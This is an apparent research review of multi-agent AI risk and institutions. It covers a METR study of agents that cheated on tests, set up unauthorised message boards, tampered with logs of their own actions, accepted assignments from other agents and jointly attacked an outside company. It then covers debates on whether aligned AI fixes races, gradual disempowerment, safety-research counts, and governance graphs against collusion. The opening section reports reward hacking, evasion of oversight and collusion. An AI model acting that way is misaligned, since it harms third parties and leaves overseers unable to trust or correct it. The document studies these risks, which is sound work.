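One explanation is that the agents were already misaligned. They were looking for ways to cheat before they found each other, and this search led them to the message board. Their instructions clearly specified the method to use. Agents often wrote in their reasoning that their actions were unintended, but this very rarely stopped them. At least 20 per cent of those METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. OpenAI researchers told METR that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and similar boards have appeared in incidents with other companies' agents.

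METR used AI to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 were responding to an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and METR didn't have time to inspect the classifications closely. If the classifications are roughly right, most of the agents thought the attack might help with their own problem.

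Törnberg puts more weight on the group, arguing that coordination gave rise to shared objectives beyond the agents' assigned tasks. He uses the incident to introduce principles for designing institutions for AI agents. Much in METR's report supports his argument. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work traceable to it. Agents developed rules for pausing a shared project or vetoing a plan, and later began signing important messages to prevent impersonation.

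Some agents risked failing their own task to get information for the others. When one hesitated to run such an experiment, another pressed it to keep its promise because the result could "save hundreds". The first agent had earlier reasoned that it should "obey collective", and it apparently decided to go ahead. Großmann quotes an agent that recognised the attack as outside its task but continued, partly because its peers were doing it.

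More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Strong social pressure could explain this, but so could the choice of sample, because METR studied only agents that had used the board, a small fraction of those OpenAI launched. Agents that find an unauthorised channel and stay on it may be unusually willing to break rules. We therefore can't infer from this figure how an ordinary agent would have behaved in the same group.

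The two explanations are compatible. The tendency to cheat seems to have come from individual agents, while the group shared its members' discoveries, divided the work and gave them another reason to continue. Because these agents were already cheating, the incident is weak evidence that aligned agents form misaligned groups. It is much stronger evidence that a group can turn cheating on a test into an attack on an outside company. METR believes the agents together reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

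This evidence is weakened by METR's reliance on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of the transcripts because they were so long. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The investigators didn't notice Sol deliberately misleading them, but METR couldn't rule it out.

Experiments could show how much the group mattered:

| Experiment | If the agents' own goals drove the attack | If group norms drove it |
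|---|---|---|
| Give one agent an impossible task and the same access, but no message board | It tries to attack outsiders | It rarely looks beyond its own test |
| Show the board to an agent whose task is solvable | It finishes its task and leaves | It joins the attack |
| Fill the board with messages telling agents to stop | Most carry on | Most stop |

Training records would help too, but METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to find out whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned fixes would address the causes. Repeating the incident may be difficult because OpenAI has deactivated the research model and says its own researchers can't use it, though they could still run the experiments on GPT-5.6 Sol.

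One OpenAI researcher told METR that the agents had been trained to collaborate with other agents in certain cases, which might explain why they accepted assignments from strangers. If so, the group's norms depended partly on a habit each agent had learned in training. Developers could train agents to refuse such assignments, but they would have to test them in groups to see whether the training worked.

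## Whether aligned AI would bring about the missing cooperation

If every AI system served its owner faithfully, the owners could ask their systems how to avoid a race that hurts them all. Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy raised this possibility in the comments on Critch's post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (31 March 2021). They were objecting to the production web, his story of automated companies that use up the resources people need to survive. Both sides thought aligned AI would help people cooperate, but they disagreed about how much, and partly about what "aligned" means.

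### Two faithful advisers

Suppose only two bottle factories are left on the river, and each board has an AI adviser that pursues only that board's goals. A careful board meets every week to review its automated management's decisions, while a board that rushes lets the management decide alone. The table shows what one factory earns each year, in millions of dollars.

| | Its rival is careful | Its rival rushes |
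|---|---|---|
| It is careful | 3 | 1 |
| It rushes | 4 | 2 |

Rushing earns a factory $1 million more whatever its rival does, so each adviser rightly recommends it. Each factory then earns $2 million, when each could have earned $3 million if neither had rushed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither adviser has made a mistake or worked against its board, so making the advisers more faithful wouldn't change their advice.

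A penalty for rushing would bring about cooperation. If a factory that rushes must pay $p$, it earns $4-p$ against a careful rival and $2-p$ against a rival that rushes. A careful factory earns 3 and 1 in those cases, so being careful is better in both if $p$ is more than 1. With a fine of $1.5 million, both boards would choose to be careful, so neither would pay it.

The advisers could notice that both boards would gain, calculate the fine and draft the contract. But somebody must find out whether the boards really meet, and somebody must be able to collect the fine. If an inspector catches a rushing factory only one year in four, the fine has to be more than $4 million. The contract might also be illegal, because competition law limits what rivals may agree on. Critch mentioned antitrust law as one reason companies fail to strike such bargains.

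The two boards could manage without a fine if they expect to compete for many years. Suppose each is careful until it discovers that the other has rushed, and then rushes for ever. Let $\delta$ be the value of next year's profit relative to this year's, and $k$ the number of years before the rival notices. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$3 \ge 4(1-\delta^k) + 2\delta^k, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta^k \ge \tfrac{1}{2}$$

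If $\delta$ is 0.9, the threat works when the rival notices within six years but not when it takes seven. It also fails if rushing can put a factory far enough ahead to buy its rival, because nobody would be left to retaliate.

### Letting AI design the cooperation

Kosoy thought the companies in the production web did harm simply because their AI systems weren't aligned with their owners. She accepted that systems aligned with different owners could still reach a result that all the owners dislike. But she suggested that people could ask these uncooperative systems to design cooperative ones. She also argued that the systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance that the others would do the same.

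This works in the two-factory game if the advisers can read each other's code. Suppose one of them adopts the rule "be careful if the other adviser has this rule too, and otherwise rush". Let $q$ be the chance that the other adviser has the rule, and $f$ the chance that it successfully fakes the rule and rushes. In all other cases both factories rush. The first factory can expect to earn

$$3q + 1f + 2(1-q-f) = 2 + q - f$$

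Always rushing would earn 2 against any of these rivals. If nobody can fake the rule, adopting it does better than always rushing however small $q$ is, as Kosoy argued. If fakes are possible, it does better only when a genuine cooperator is more likely than a successful fake. Her argument therefore depends on AI systems being able to verify each other, and people can't yet reliably verify large models.

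AI might also serve as the enforcer. In the forecast *AI 2027*, American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a third system whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty between the two countries, whatever orders it receives later. Each government would still have to be convinced that the new system did not secretly favor the other, and give it enough power to punish a superpower.

Kosoy called it only plausible that solving alignment for single systems would be enough, and she wanted more research on the question. She also suspected that aligned systems would need a significant head start over unaligned ones.

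### When a company stops serving its owners

Christiano asked Critch to identify the decision at which an aligned company turns against its shareholders. He argued that an aligned company would also automate, trade with other automated companies, and produce about as efficiently as they do. In his view, competition can explain why companies produce and invest so much, but not why their owners never get to enjoy the proceeds. If food and oxygen were running out, an aligned company would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. Long before then, its automated chief executive would have explained to the board where things were heading.

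Critch answered that the board would have given up those meetings. At first, the automated chief executive checks in regularly so that the board can correct it. These meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to hold fewer. It may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but none manages to arrange it. In Critch's view, alignment comes in degrees, and each board knowingly gives up a little of it for speed.

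Christiano replied that this chief executive is misaligned. To him, a standard example of misalignment is an AI that keeps its owners happy from one decision to the next while drifting away from what they really want. Another is an AI that behaves well only when somebody can check, even though it understands that its actions will lead to its owners' deaths. He agreed that an aligned system wouldn't automatically be good at bargaining.

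Christiano is right by his own definition, because a system that knowingly lets its owners die isn't trying to do what they want. But an aligned system could still let them die unknowingly. He acknowledged that aligned AI systems, like people, might not see the process, but he found it hard to say why without a clearer account of how it worked. Another commenter thought the disagreement might depend on how hard the check-ins are. The system starts out only slightly misaligned if one team could do them in a couple of days, but Christiano's description fits better if they take a large part of the effort that went into training it.

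The two-factory game also supports Christiano's view when the stakes are high enough. Suppose that if both factories rush, they ruin the river and each loses a further $100 million. A board that sees its rival rushing would now earn $1 million by being careful and lose $98 million by rushing. Its adviser would tell it to be careful, even without a fine or treaty.

But with many factories, the dilemma can return. Suppose there are twenty again, and rushing earns each one an extra $1 million but adds a 0.9 per cent chance of a disaster that costs every factory $100 million. For a single board, the extra risk has an expected cost of at most $900,000, so its adviser still recommends rushing. If all twenty boards follow this advice, the chance of disaster is about 17 per cent, and each factory earns $1 million but has an expected loss of about $17 million.

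### Governments with aligned advisers

One commenter in 2021 thought the real world had few enough important players to avoid this. The combined economy of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan was over $40 trillion and China's was over $14 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. A handful of governments could therefore regulate their own companies, force smaller countries to comply and accept a large cost while staying ahead. Aligned AI advisers would tell the leaders that an uncontrolled race would kill them along with everyone else, which would give them a selfish reason to agree, much as they have had to avoid nuclear war. The commenter added that this could change if AI let small firms or countries match the superpowers before anyone could stop them.

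Critch remained worried, putting the chance at 10 per cent or more that, this century, two or more cultures will gradually give up control over their technology until humanity dies out. He put the chance of a single power taking over the world at about 3 per cent at most. These are personal judgements, and he said both had fallen over the previous three years. The other commenter conceded that the United States and China might wreck the world by knowingly taking enormous risks, even with aligned AI advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't. On this view, reasonably good alignment would remove most of the danger.

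Someone else described a war in which no AI betrays anyone. Leaders let AI systems make most military decisions, wrongly believing the systems are very good at it. The systems recommend, in good faith, threats that will be carried out automatically. A crisis triggers the threats, and the fighting moves too fast for people to intervene. The commenter who trusted governments to cooperate doubted that leaders would irreversibly hand so much control to systems so bad at forecasting. The reply was that leaders who had seen AI outperform people in many other fields might assume it would also do so in war.

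This war is compatible with Christiano's definition, which allows an aligned assistant to make terrible mistakes. How likely it is depends on whether AI becomes good at judging the risks of bargaining before leaders start relying on it to do so. A leader could ask the adviser for a forecast, but it would be hard to tell how reliable the forecast was, because there have been few wars between nuclear powers to test such forecasts on.

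### How much human values cost

Christiano expected the cost of preserving human values to be too small for competition to eliminate them. He imagined an economy in which people on average save 99 per cent of their income, while he saves 95 per cent and spends the rest on living well. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, his share of the world's wealth would have fallen by about half. If wealth simply grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is smaller. When the economy grows by a factor $G$, someone who saves a fraction $s$ while the average is $\bar{s}$ has their share multiplied by

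$$G^{\,s/\bar{s}\,-\,1}$$

With Christiano's numbers this is about 0.69, so he would lose roughly a third. But somebody who saved only 50 per cent would keep about 1 per cent of their original share. The argument therefore works if people need to spend only a small part of a very large income. Christiano thought this would be the case, and noted that taxes already transfer far more than this from high savers to low savers.

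Critch agreed that supporting people would take few resources in the long run, but he thought that ignoring human values could give a decisive advantage early on. He described two cultures that both want to preserve those values. Within one, a group that cares only about efficiency gains influence and makes its culture more productive. The other culture falls behind and copies it. Each change is too small to make the leaders negotiate, and by the time the loss is obvious, they have little power to reverse it.

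Christiano asked why people who want only power would outcompete people who want a good future and invest to get it. Critch answered that the efficiency-minded parts of rival cultures would cooperate with each other better than the cultures themselves could. Christiano didn't see why, since an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would lose money and would serve the United States better by selling those methods. Critch pointed out that two automated monopolies might agree to charge each other less if both gained. That's true, but two companies that served their shareholders perfectly would make the same deal, so the example doesn't explain how the shareholders lose out.

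### Asking for advice

A similar argument began in 2025 over gradual disempowerment, the subject of *Gradual Disempowerment* and its conference version, *Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). One sceptic doubted that humanity would gradually lose its influence if developers could align each AI system with a person at little extra cost.

The sceptic expected people to ask their AI systems what would happen under different ways of running companies and governments, and to reject any that the AI predicted would leave everyone powerless. Shareholders, board members and heads of government all want to keep their power, and they could vote or give orders to protect it. The sceptic thought this selfishness would be enough to keep some people in control, even if they never coordinated. The sceptic considered it a serious but separate danger that a small group might use AI to take power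 from everybody else.

One of the paper's authors replied that even powerful people have less freedom than this assumes. Chief executives and prime ministers often serve the needs of the institutions they lead, and get status and money in return. Companies and states, not individuals, develop and use most AI. If the systems are aligned with those institutions, people could lose influence because the institutions serve them much less than they seem to. The author also asked who would be seeking the AI's advice. A citizen's AI might tell her that only a massive reform of the government would protect her influence. It might then explain that it can't help with that because the government's AI systems are watching it, and offer her mental health advice instead.

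Even a private and honest adviser can't help someone who doesn't want to listen. Another participant proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", by which an AI that satisfies the preferences of unwise people won't make them wiser. Suppose a board member would rather not question the strategy that made her rich. She also wants to keep control of her company, and she can't have both. What her adviser should do depends on what we mean by "aligned":

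| What the adviser tries to do | How it treats the board member |
|---|---|
| Follow her instructions | It keeps quiet because she told it not to raise the subject |
| Do what she wants overall | It warns her that her wishes conflict, then lets her decide |
| Do what she would want after careful thought | It keeps raising the subject, perhaps against her orders |
| Help the company survive and grow | It keeps her comfortable while the company needs her less and less |

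The sceptic was thinking of the second or third kind of adviser, while the author feared that developers would build the fourth. The third kind protects her best, but it means somebody else has decided which of her wishes count.

However, not everyone has to take their AI's advice. One commenter adapted an argument of Christiano's to the case where only 1 per cent of people do. Humanity's control over the future might then shrink a hundredfold, an enormous loss, but those people would keep their share of that control and could help others to listen to their AIs.

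### Whether everyone loses power or only most people

One critic of the paper argued that the most convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. The critic could imagine everyone losing power even if developers solved the technical problem of alignment, but guessed that this was a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

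The critic's main reason was ownership. If people stop earning wages, income from capital still goes to its owners, and AI systems can invest it for them. If AI systems earn wages of their own, people can tax those wages. Whoever has the money also decides which films, songs and ideas find an audience. Only a few dozen people would run the leading states and AI companies, and they would deal with each other repeatedly, so they would have a good chance of reaching an agreement like the one between the two factories. In the worst case, they could sit in bunkers while their AI systems competed, then take charge of the winnings.

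This would do little to reassure a resident of the river town who owns no shares. The critic agreed that this route to concentrated power matters, and that it differs from a coup because nobody has to plan it.

The critic also tried to build the strongest case for the paper and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power. Most people prefer systems that flatter them and play down the long-term risks, and these people gradually come to accept AI spending resources on its own projects, even worthless ones such as making paperclips. The few who insist on honest AI launch fewer companies, and their share of the economy shrinks. The critic wasn't sure that this partial alignment could last, because millions of AI systems would be working on alignment for years and might either solve it or turn out to be much less trustworthy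 than people had thought.

In other discussions of the paper, its authors conceded some of these points. One said that the paper hadn't explained well enough how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover, and that gradual disempowerment matters partly because it makes a takeover more likely. The same author expected that the first assumption to fail would be that AI systems have no rights. If AI systems could own property and keep what they earned, the critic's argument about capital would be much weaker.

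Another author thought that even a perfectly aligned representative for every person might not solve their shared problems, but wasn't certain. The author thought the answer depended mainly on whether such problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. AI diplomats might end an arms race between cities, but they might also race to make threats that nobody can take back, or turn down a complicated deal because they expect their side to eventually lose its power as a result.

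The same author compared humanity to monkeys that live in a valuable forest beside a city. Some of the monkeys have loyal human advocates, but the advocates can't earn as much as people who work only for themselves. Developers and tax collectors keep trying to take the forest. Eventually even the monkeys with investments have to sell their land, and then the rent bankrupts them. Whether this happens depends partly on who makes the city's laws, which the monkeys have never done. It also depends on whether rents grow faster than the monkeys' investments, which is close to what Christiano and Critch disagreed about.

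### One-off and recurring costs

A defender of the paper offered a simple model in which two teams of people and AI compete, and whichever has more power at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B gives its AI the same instruction but requires that its people stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would survive, with its people no longer in control.

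The sceptic who had expected people to ask for advice questioned why only one team could survive, and why team B's condition would put it at much of a disadvantage. An aligned AI could pursue power for team B in exactly the same way, as long as it kept people alive and left them the final say over the resources. Feeding everyone takes only about 1 per cent of the world's output today, and would take a smaller share of a larger economy. Team B would then have almost an even chance of winning.

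The sceptic also considered the case where alignment isn't solved yet. Suppose the teams' starting positions differ by up to three months in either direction, with every gap equally likely, and team B stops for a month to work on alignment. Team B still finishes first if it began more than a month ahead, which happens a third of the time. If the month's work succeeds half the time, team B has a one in six chance of winning with aligned AI. That is a third of an even chance, but team B has to accept this reduction only once.

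Even a small loss of power from staying aligned would be far worse if it recurred. If staying aligned reduces team B's power relative to team A by 1 per cent once, team B keeps 99 per cent. If this happens every week, team B keeps $0.99^{52}$, or about 59 per cent, after a year and about half a per cent after ten years. The sceptic saw this as a central point of disagreement.

The defender gave two reasons to expect the competitive disadvantage of safety to recur. Even if a system is aligned, getting strong evidence of this would probably stay expensive, and a rival who skips that step can release its product sooner. An aligned system might also honestly tell its owners that it can build a successor that will keep them ahead but has only a 90 per cent chance of being aligned. Owners who are afraid of losing may accept. If they accept seven such offers in a row, the chance that every successor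 was aligned is $0.9^7$, or about 48 per cent, even though every offer was honest.

Supporting people is another recurring cost. One participant argued that a company that kept its human staff would lose its investors to a fully automated rival, much as the bottle factory that kept its human managers lost money. The sceptic agreed that most people might soon be out of work, but said the owners could keep control of the automated company and cheaply support everyone else. The participant then asked whether a country that supported its people would lose to one that spent everything on power.

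Aligned AI might reduce the extra work of staying aligned, for example by finding easier ways to check each new system. An agreement could instead require both teams to do this work. Team B would then not fall behind by staying aligned, even if it had to repeat the work every week, but only if somebody could check that team A was doing it too.

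## Whether research neglects institutions

Critics say that AI safety researchers neglect questions about institutions. For example, an agreement that binds both teams needs inspectors, and someone has to work out what they should look for. Step 4 of the critics' argument, that effort should move from alignment research to institutions, depends on this claim of neglect.

Neglect can mean that there are few papers on institutions, that the people who study them get little funding, or that their work has low standing in the field. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a charity might fund studies of AI regulation generously while the best-known conferences reject them.

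### Three definitions of the field

Any count of papers needs a rule for what to include. *What Is AI Safety?* compares three definitions of the field. The one it defends includes all research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI, so work on bias, audits and regulation counts. A narrower definition covers only catastrophes, mostly from future systems. The third treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering. It would exclude a proposal to license large training runs, because writing one doesn't require engineering methods.

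Suppose someone collects 100 papers on the problems AI causes. Seventy are technical, of which 40 are about catastrophes and 30 are about present harms. The other 30 are about institutions. Ten of these are about preventing catastrophes, 15 are about reducing present harms, and five are about who has the right to hold power over AI. Five of the 15 institutional papers on present harms are audits that use engineering methods, as all the technical papers do.

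| What counts as AI safety | Papers counted | About institutions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only work that uses engineering methods | 75 | 5 | 7% |
| Only work on catastrophes | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| All work that aims to reduce harm | 95 | 25 | 26% |
| All 100 papers | 100 | 30 | 30% |

These papers could support a claim that 7 per cent of AI safety research concerns institutions under a narrow definition, or 26 per cent under a broader one. Even the broader definition leaves out the five papers on power. As *What Is AI Safety?* points out, research on power and legitimacy often isn't about reducing harm. A researcher may ask whether a company has any right to decide what millions of people read, even if its decisions turn out well.

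### What the counts of papers show

*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and found a great deal of work on practical problems with current systems, such as making models harder to attack and explaining how they reach their answers. This counts against the complaint that AI safety researchers only think about extinction. It does less to answer the complaint that they neglect institutions, because both topics concern single systems.

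Counts of what companies publish give the critics more support. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, selected 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI dated January 2020 to March 2025. They compared five leading AI companies with six universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear after release, such as bias. Overloaded courts and runaway police patrols are also problems that appear after release. The researchers also found gaps in work on health care, finance, misinformation and addictive design.

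An earlier count, *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Multi-agent safety was one of three approaches with few or no papers, and Delaney and colleagues didn't expect the companies to gain much more incentive to pursue it. Anthropic researchers have since published the study of AI organisations by Shen and colleagues, so the gap has begun to close. The 2024 count excluded governance papers, so it can't show whether companies neglect governance.

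Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap!*, measured how often researchers in AI safety and AI ethics write papers together. They used 6,442 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning and language technology between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within one of the two communities.

That percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the size of each community. If a fraction $p$ of researchers belong to one community and they all choose partners at random, the share of collaborations that stay within a community is

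$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is 50 per cent if the communities are the same size, but 82 per cent if one is nine times as large as the other. A more informative finding is that about 5 per cent of the papers accounted for more than 85 per cent of the links between the communities, so the two would become more separate if a few people stopped working with both. The study covers ethics, though, which overlaps only partly with research on institutions, and lawyers and political scientists don't usually publish at the conferences it covers.

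### How many people work on each

Staff numbers are a rough guide to funding, although technical research also has to pay for computing. Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 300 full-time staff worked on technical AI safety in 2022 and 100 on non-technical AI safety, rising to 600 and 500 in 2025. The non-technical share rose from a quarter to almost half in those three years. "Non-technical" covers more than research on institutions, so these figures are an upper limit on the number of people doing that research in the organisations he sampled.

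The change weakens step 4. Suppose each new researcher adds a little less than the one before, so that a field of $n$ people produces a benefit of $k \ln n$. The next person then adds about $k/n$. If $k$ is the same for both fields, an extra person in 2022 would have achieved three times as much in non-technical work as in technical work. By 2025 the ratio would have fallen to 1.2. To claim a larger advantage, a critic has to argue that $k$ is larger for institutions. Nobody has measured $k$ for either field, so Shah could only guess where an extra technical researcher would do more good.

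### Governance as a separate field

Alignment researchers can answer that governance is a large field of its own, so its absence from technical papers is weak evidence that research neglects it. McAleese's estimates support this answer for 2025, and so does a study that asked a large group of experts which subjects they knew about.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. 57 per cent of them claimed expertise in failures of governance, compared with 46 per cent for AI that pursues goals in conflict with people's. This partly reflects how the researchers chose the panel. To qualify, people needed to have worked in a relevant job or published on AI governance and risk, so governance specialists probably make up a larger share of the panel than of the field.

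The same figures also show a weakness in the answer. Only 29 per cent of the panel claimed expertise in the concentration of power and 25 per cent in competition between developers or states, and someone can work on governance without studying either. For example, a law that makes every developer test its models is an institution, but it mainly reduces $S$, the risk from single systems, and may do little about $T$, the rest. Counting everyone in governance therefore exaggerates how many people work on the threats that concern critics.

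Dividing the work also requires each field to use what the other learns. An inspector checking whether a company aligned its new model needs a test from alignment researchers, and those researchers need to know what evidence a court would accept. *What Is AI Safety?* argues that a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts governments consult. A researcher whose work falls outside those boundaries may therefore have little influence, even if she has many colleagues.

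### How experts rank the risks

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that companies and governments continue as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

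These are the five risks with the highest average severity, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Risk | Severity if nothing changes | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | Chance of catastrophe with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
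| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

So two of the five are structural. Misalignment started at about 17 per cent and fell to 9 per cent with precautions, close to the figures for competition. Multi-agent risks were not in the top five for severity, nor in the top five when each expert chose the three risks that worried them most. Concentration of power came second on that list. But the experts gave each of the 24 risks, including multi-agent risks, at least a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe even with precautions.

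The percentages look alarming partly because the study set a low threshold for catastrophe. Financial losses of $100 billion qualified, as did more than a million deaths or the worldwide collapse of democracy. Saeri and colleagues also warn that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually worried. The order of the top five is uncertain because their severity scores differ by only 0.05.

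The high ranking of competition supports the critics less than it seems to. The study defined this risk as a race that makes developers or states more likely to release unsafe and error-prone systems. Much of the harm would therefore come from faults in those systems, and better alignment methods could prevent some of it if they were practical for a company in a hurry to use. Concentration of power fits the critics' argument better, because a system that faithfully serves a small group can help that group take control. One expert called it perhaps the most stubborn risk, because the organisations that develop AI often stand to benefit most from it.

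MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, suggests that structural problems may be difficult to solve with safeguards on AI models alone, and mentions competition policy and labour protections as possible additions. The survey covered how severe each risk was and who should deal with it, but not how much research each risk receives or which remedies would work. Experts took structural risks about as seriously as misalignment, which would make any neglect of structural risks more worrying, but the survey can't establish whether research neglects them.

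### What changed in 2026

Research agendas now include more work on institutions. The 2025 Singapore Consensus divided safety research into risk assessment, development and control. Researchers, companies and governments met again in May 2026, and the new edition adds societal resilience as a fourth part. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They added resilience because they thought growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention alone wasn't enough.

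The new part calls for research on monitoring, on preparing for and recovering from accidents, and on institutions for AI agents. The monitoring research would include secure ways for outside authorities to learn how companies use their most capable models internally. To help with accidents, companies and countries would share reports of AI incidents, as competing aircraft manufacturers share accident data. Agents would carry identification so that people could trace what they did, and other systems would record agents' reputations, make contracts between them and settle their disputes. The contributors want such institutions partly to prevent gradual disempowerment, but they aren't sure that existing institutions will adapt quickly enough.

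This part is still short, partly because the Consensus is about technical research. It takes up six of the 34 pages that set out research priorities, compared with 14 for building trustworthy systems. Institutions for agents get about two of those six pages, and some of the other four concern technical tools such as watermarks for AI-generated text. However, another technical method would not have helped with some of the past year's prominent incidents. The Consensus notes in its conclusion that researchers had known for years how to prevent them, and that market incentives had not been enough to make companies do so.

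Employees of AI companies have also asked for institutions. In July 2026, more than 1,100 of them signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for government-backed tools to pace AI development. Such tools could help companies slow down together, so that none loses ground by slowing down alone. However, a letter takes much less work than a research programme, and the number of signatures doesn't show how many colleagues disagreed.

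### Which charge the figures support

The claim that there are few papers on institutions is strongest for AI companies between 2020 and early 2025. Their safety research focused on models before release, and until mid-2024 they published almost nothing on how several AI systems behave together. No comparable count of papers shows that universities, law schools and policy institutes neglected research on institutions in those years.

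The criticism that research on institutions gets too little money fits 2022, when about three people worked on technical safety for each person in non-technical work, but not 2025, at least for governance in general. It may still be true of research on competition and concentrated power, but these staff estimates don't separate those topics from other governance work.

Low standing is the hardest of the three to measure. *What Is AI Safety?* gives good evidence that, up to about 2024, many researchers and organisations defined the field around catastrophes from future systems and treated most social harms as marginal. This was less true by 2026, when the field's main international agenda included a separate part on societal resilience. The claim that AI safety ignores institutions is therefore a few years out of date. Researchers now study institutions, but mostly as a way to make developers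 build safer models, and much less as a way to manage competition and power among people whose models already work.

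## Whether institutions can hold where alignment falls short

Moving effort from alignment to institutions makes sense only if the institutions would work. Großmann objects that nobody can guarantee how an AI system will behave in open-ended use, but the same is true of courts and regulators. Chai (2026), in *Alignment as Institutional Design*, proposes organising the parts of an AI system like an economy, but concedes that even good design can only make misalignment costly, detectable and correctable. Critics who accept that standard for institutions should accept it for alignment too.

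Some proposals set rules for AI agents that deal with each other, while others rely on institutions to govern the people and companies that build and use AI. Experiments have begun to test the rules for agents. The evidence on governing people and companies comes mostly from laws and promises.

### A governance graph for the river

In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) propose controlling AI agents from outside with a "governance graph". Each agent has a state, such as active or suspended, that determines what it may do. A public file, the manifest, lists the states, the moves between them and what triggers each move. Two programs enforce these rules without needing information about an agent's goals. The Oracle checks public records for violations, and the Controller applies the penalties.

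Suppose the town limits how much waste each of the twenty bottle factories may release in a week, and a meter catches half of all violations. Treating the waste costs a factory $300 a week, and closing for a week costs it $1,000. The simplest graph has two states. A factory is active until the meter catches it, then suspended for a week, then active again. Breaking the limit saves $300 but has an expected cost of 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, so a controller that cares only about profit will obey. In general, a penalty $F$ deters a violation that gains $g$ if

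$$dF \ge g$$

where $d$ is the chance of detection. In this case the meter has to catch at least 30 per cent of violations.

A graph with two states imposes the same penalty for a small spill as for months of dumping. Pierucci and colleagues therefore also describe graphs that add warnings and fines, but the extra states can create loopholes. Suppose a first violation brings only a warning, which lapses after four clean weeks. A controller can break the limit until the meter detects the violation, which takes two weeks on average, then comply for four weeks and repeat. It breaks the limit a third of the time and never pays a fine. Pierucci and colleagues want designers to test graphs for such "zero-cost cycles".

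They compare training an AI system to teaching it a norm, such as "factories must not exceed the limit". The system may ignore the norm when breaking it would help with its task. The graph turns the norm into a rule by adding a consequence for breaking it.

They also claim that a graph is easier to check than the agents it governs. Agents that behave well alone may misbehave together, so an inspector would have to test every pair of agents, which means 190 pairs for twenty controllers and about 720,000 for the 1,200 agents on the message board in the Hugging Face incident. Designers would need to check a graph only once, however many agents it governs. But the proof that obeying is in an agent's interest covers only cases where one agent changes its behaviour at a time. A group may gain more by breaking a rule together than any member could alone, so a penalty that works for twenty agents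 may be too small for a thousand.

### A test with two firms

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested the idea in a companion paper, also called *Institutional AI*. Two AI agents each ran a firm, and both firms made the same two products. In each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make. The more the firms made of a product in total, the lower its price. The agents saw up to 30 rounds of past results and kept notes, but couldn't message each other.

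The experiment builds on one by Lin and colleagues (2024), in which agents divided the market between them without being told to. In that experiment, the price of a product was $100 minus 50 cents for every unit the firms made in total. Suppose one firm can make the first product for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. The table compares three possible results of a round.

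| | Firms compete | Each makes only its cheaper product | Each makes 80 of its cheaper product and 5 of the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units of each product | 73 | 60 | 85 |
| Price | $63 | $70 | $57.50 |
| Profit per firm | $1,444 | $1,800 | $1,438 |

"Compete" means neither firm could earn more by changing only its own output. Dividing the market completely earns each firm $356 more per round than competing, at the buyers' expense. Each agent would be serving its owner faithfully, so this is the kind of harm critics say alignment can't prevent.

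Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The agents had no rules against collusion in the first and a written ban in their instructions in the second. In the third, a governance graph imposed warnings, then fines, then suspension. The first level of fine was 35 per cent of a round's profit. For the firms that divided the market completely, that would be $630, enough to deter them if they expected to be fined in at least 56 per cent of rounds. The researchers scored collusion from 0 to 4.

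| | No rules | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
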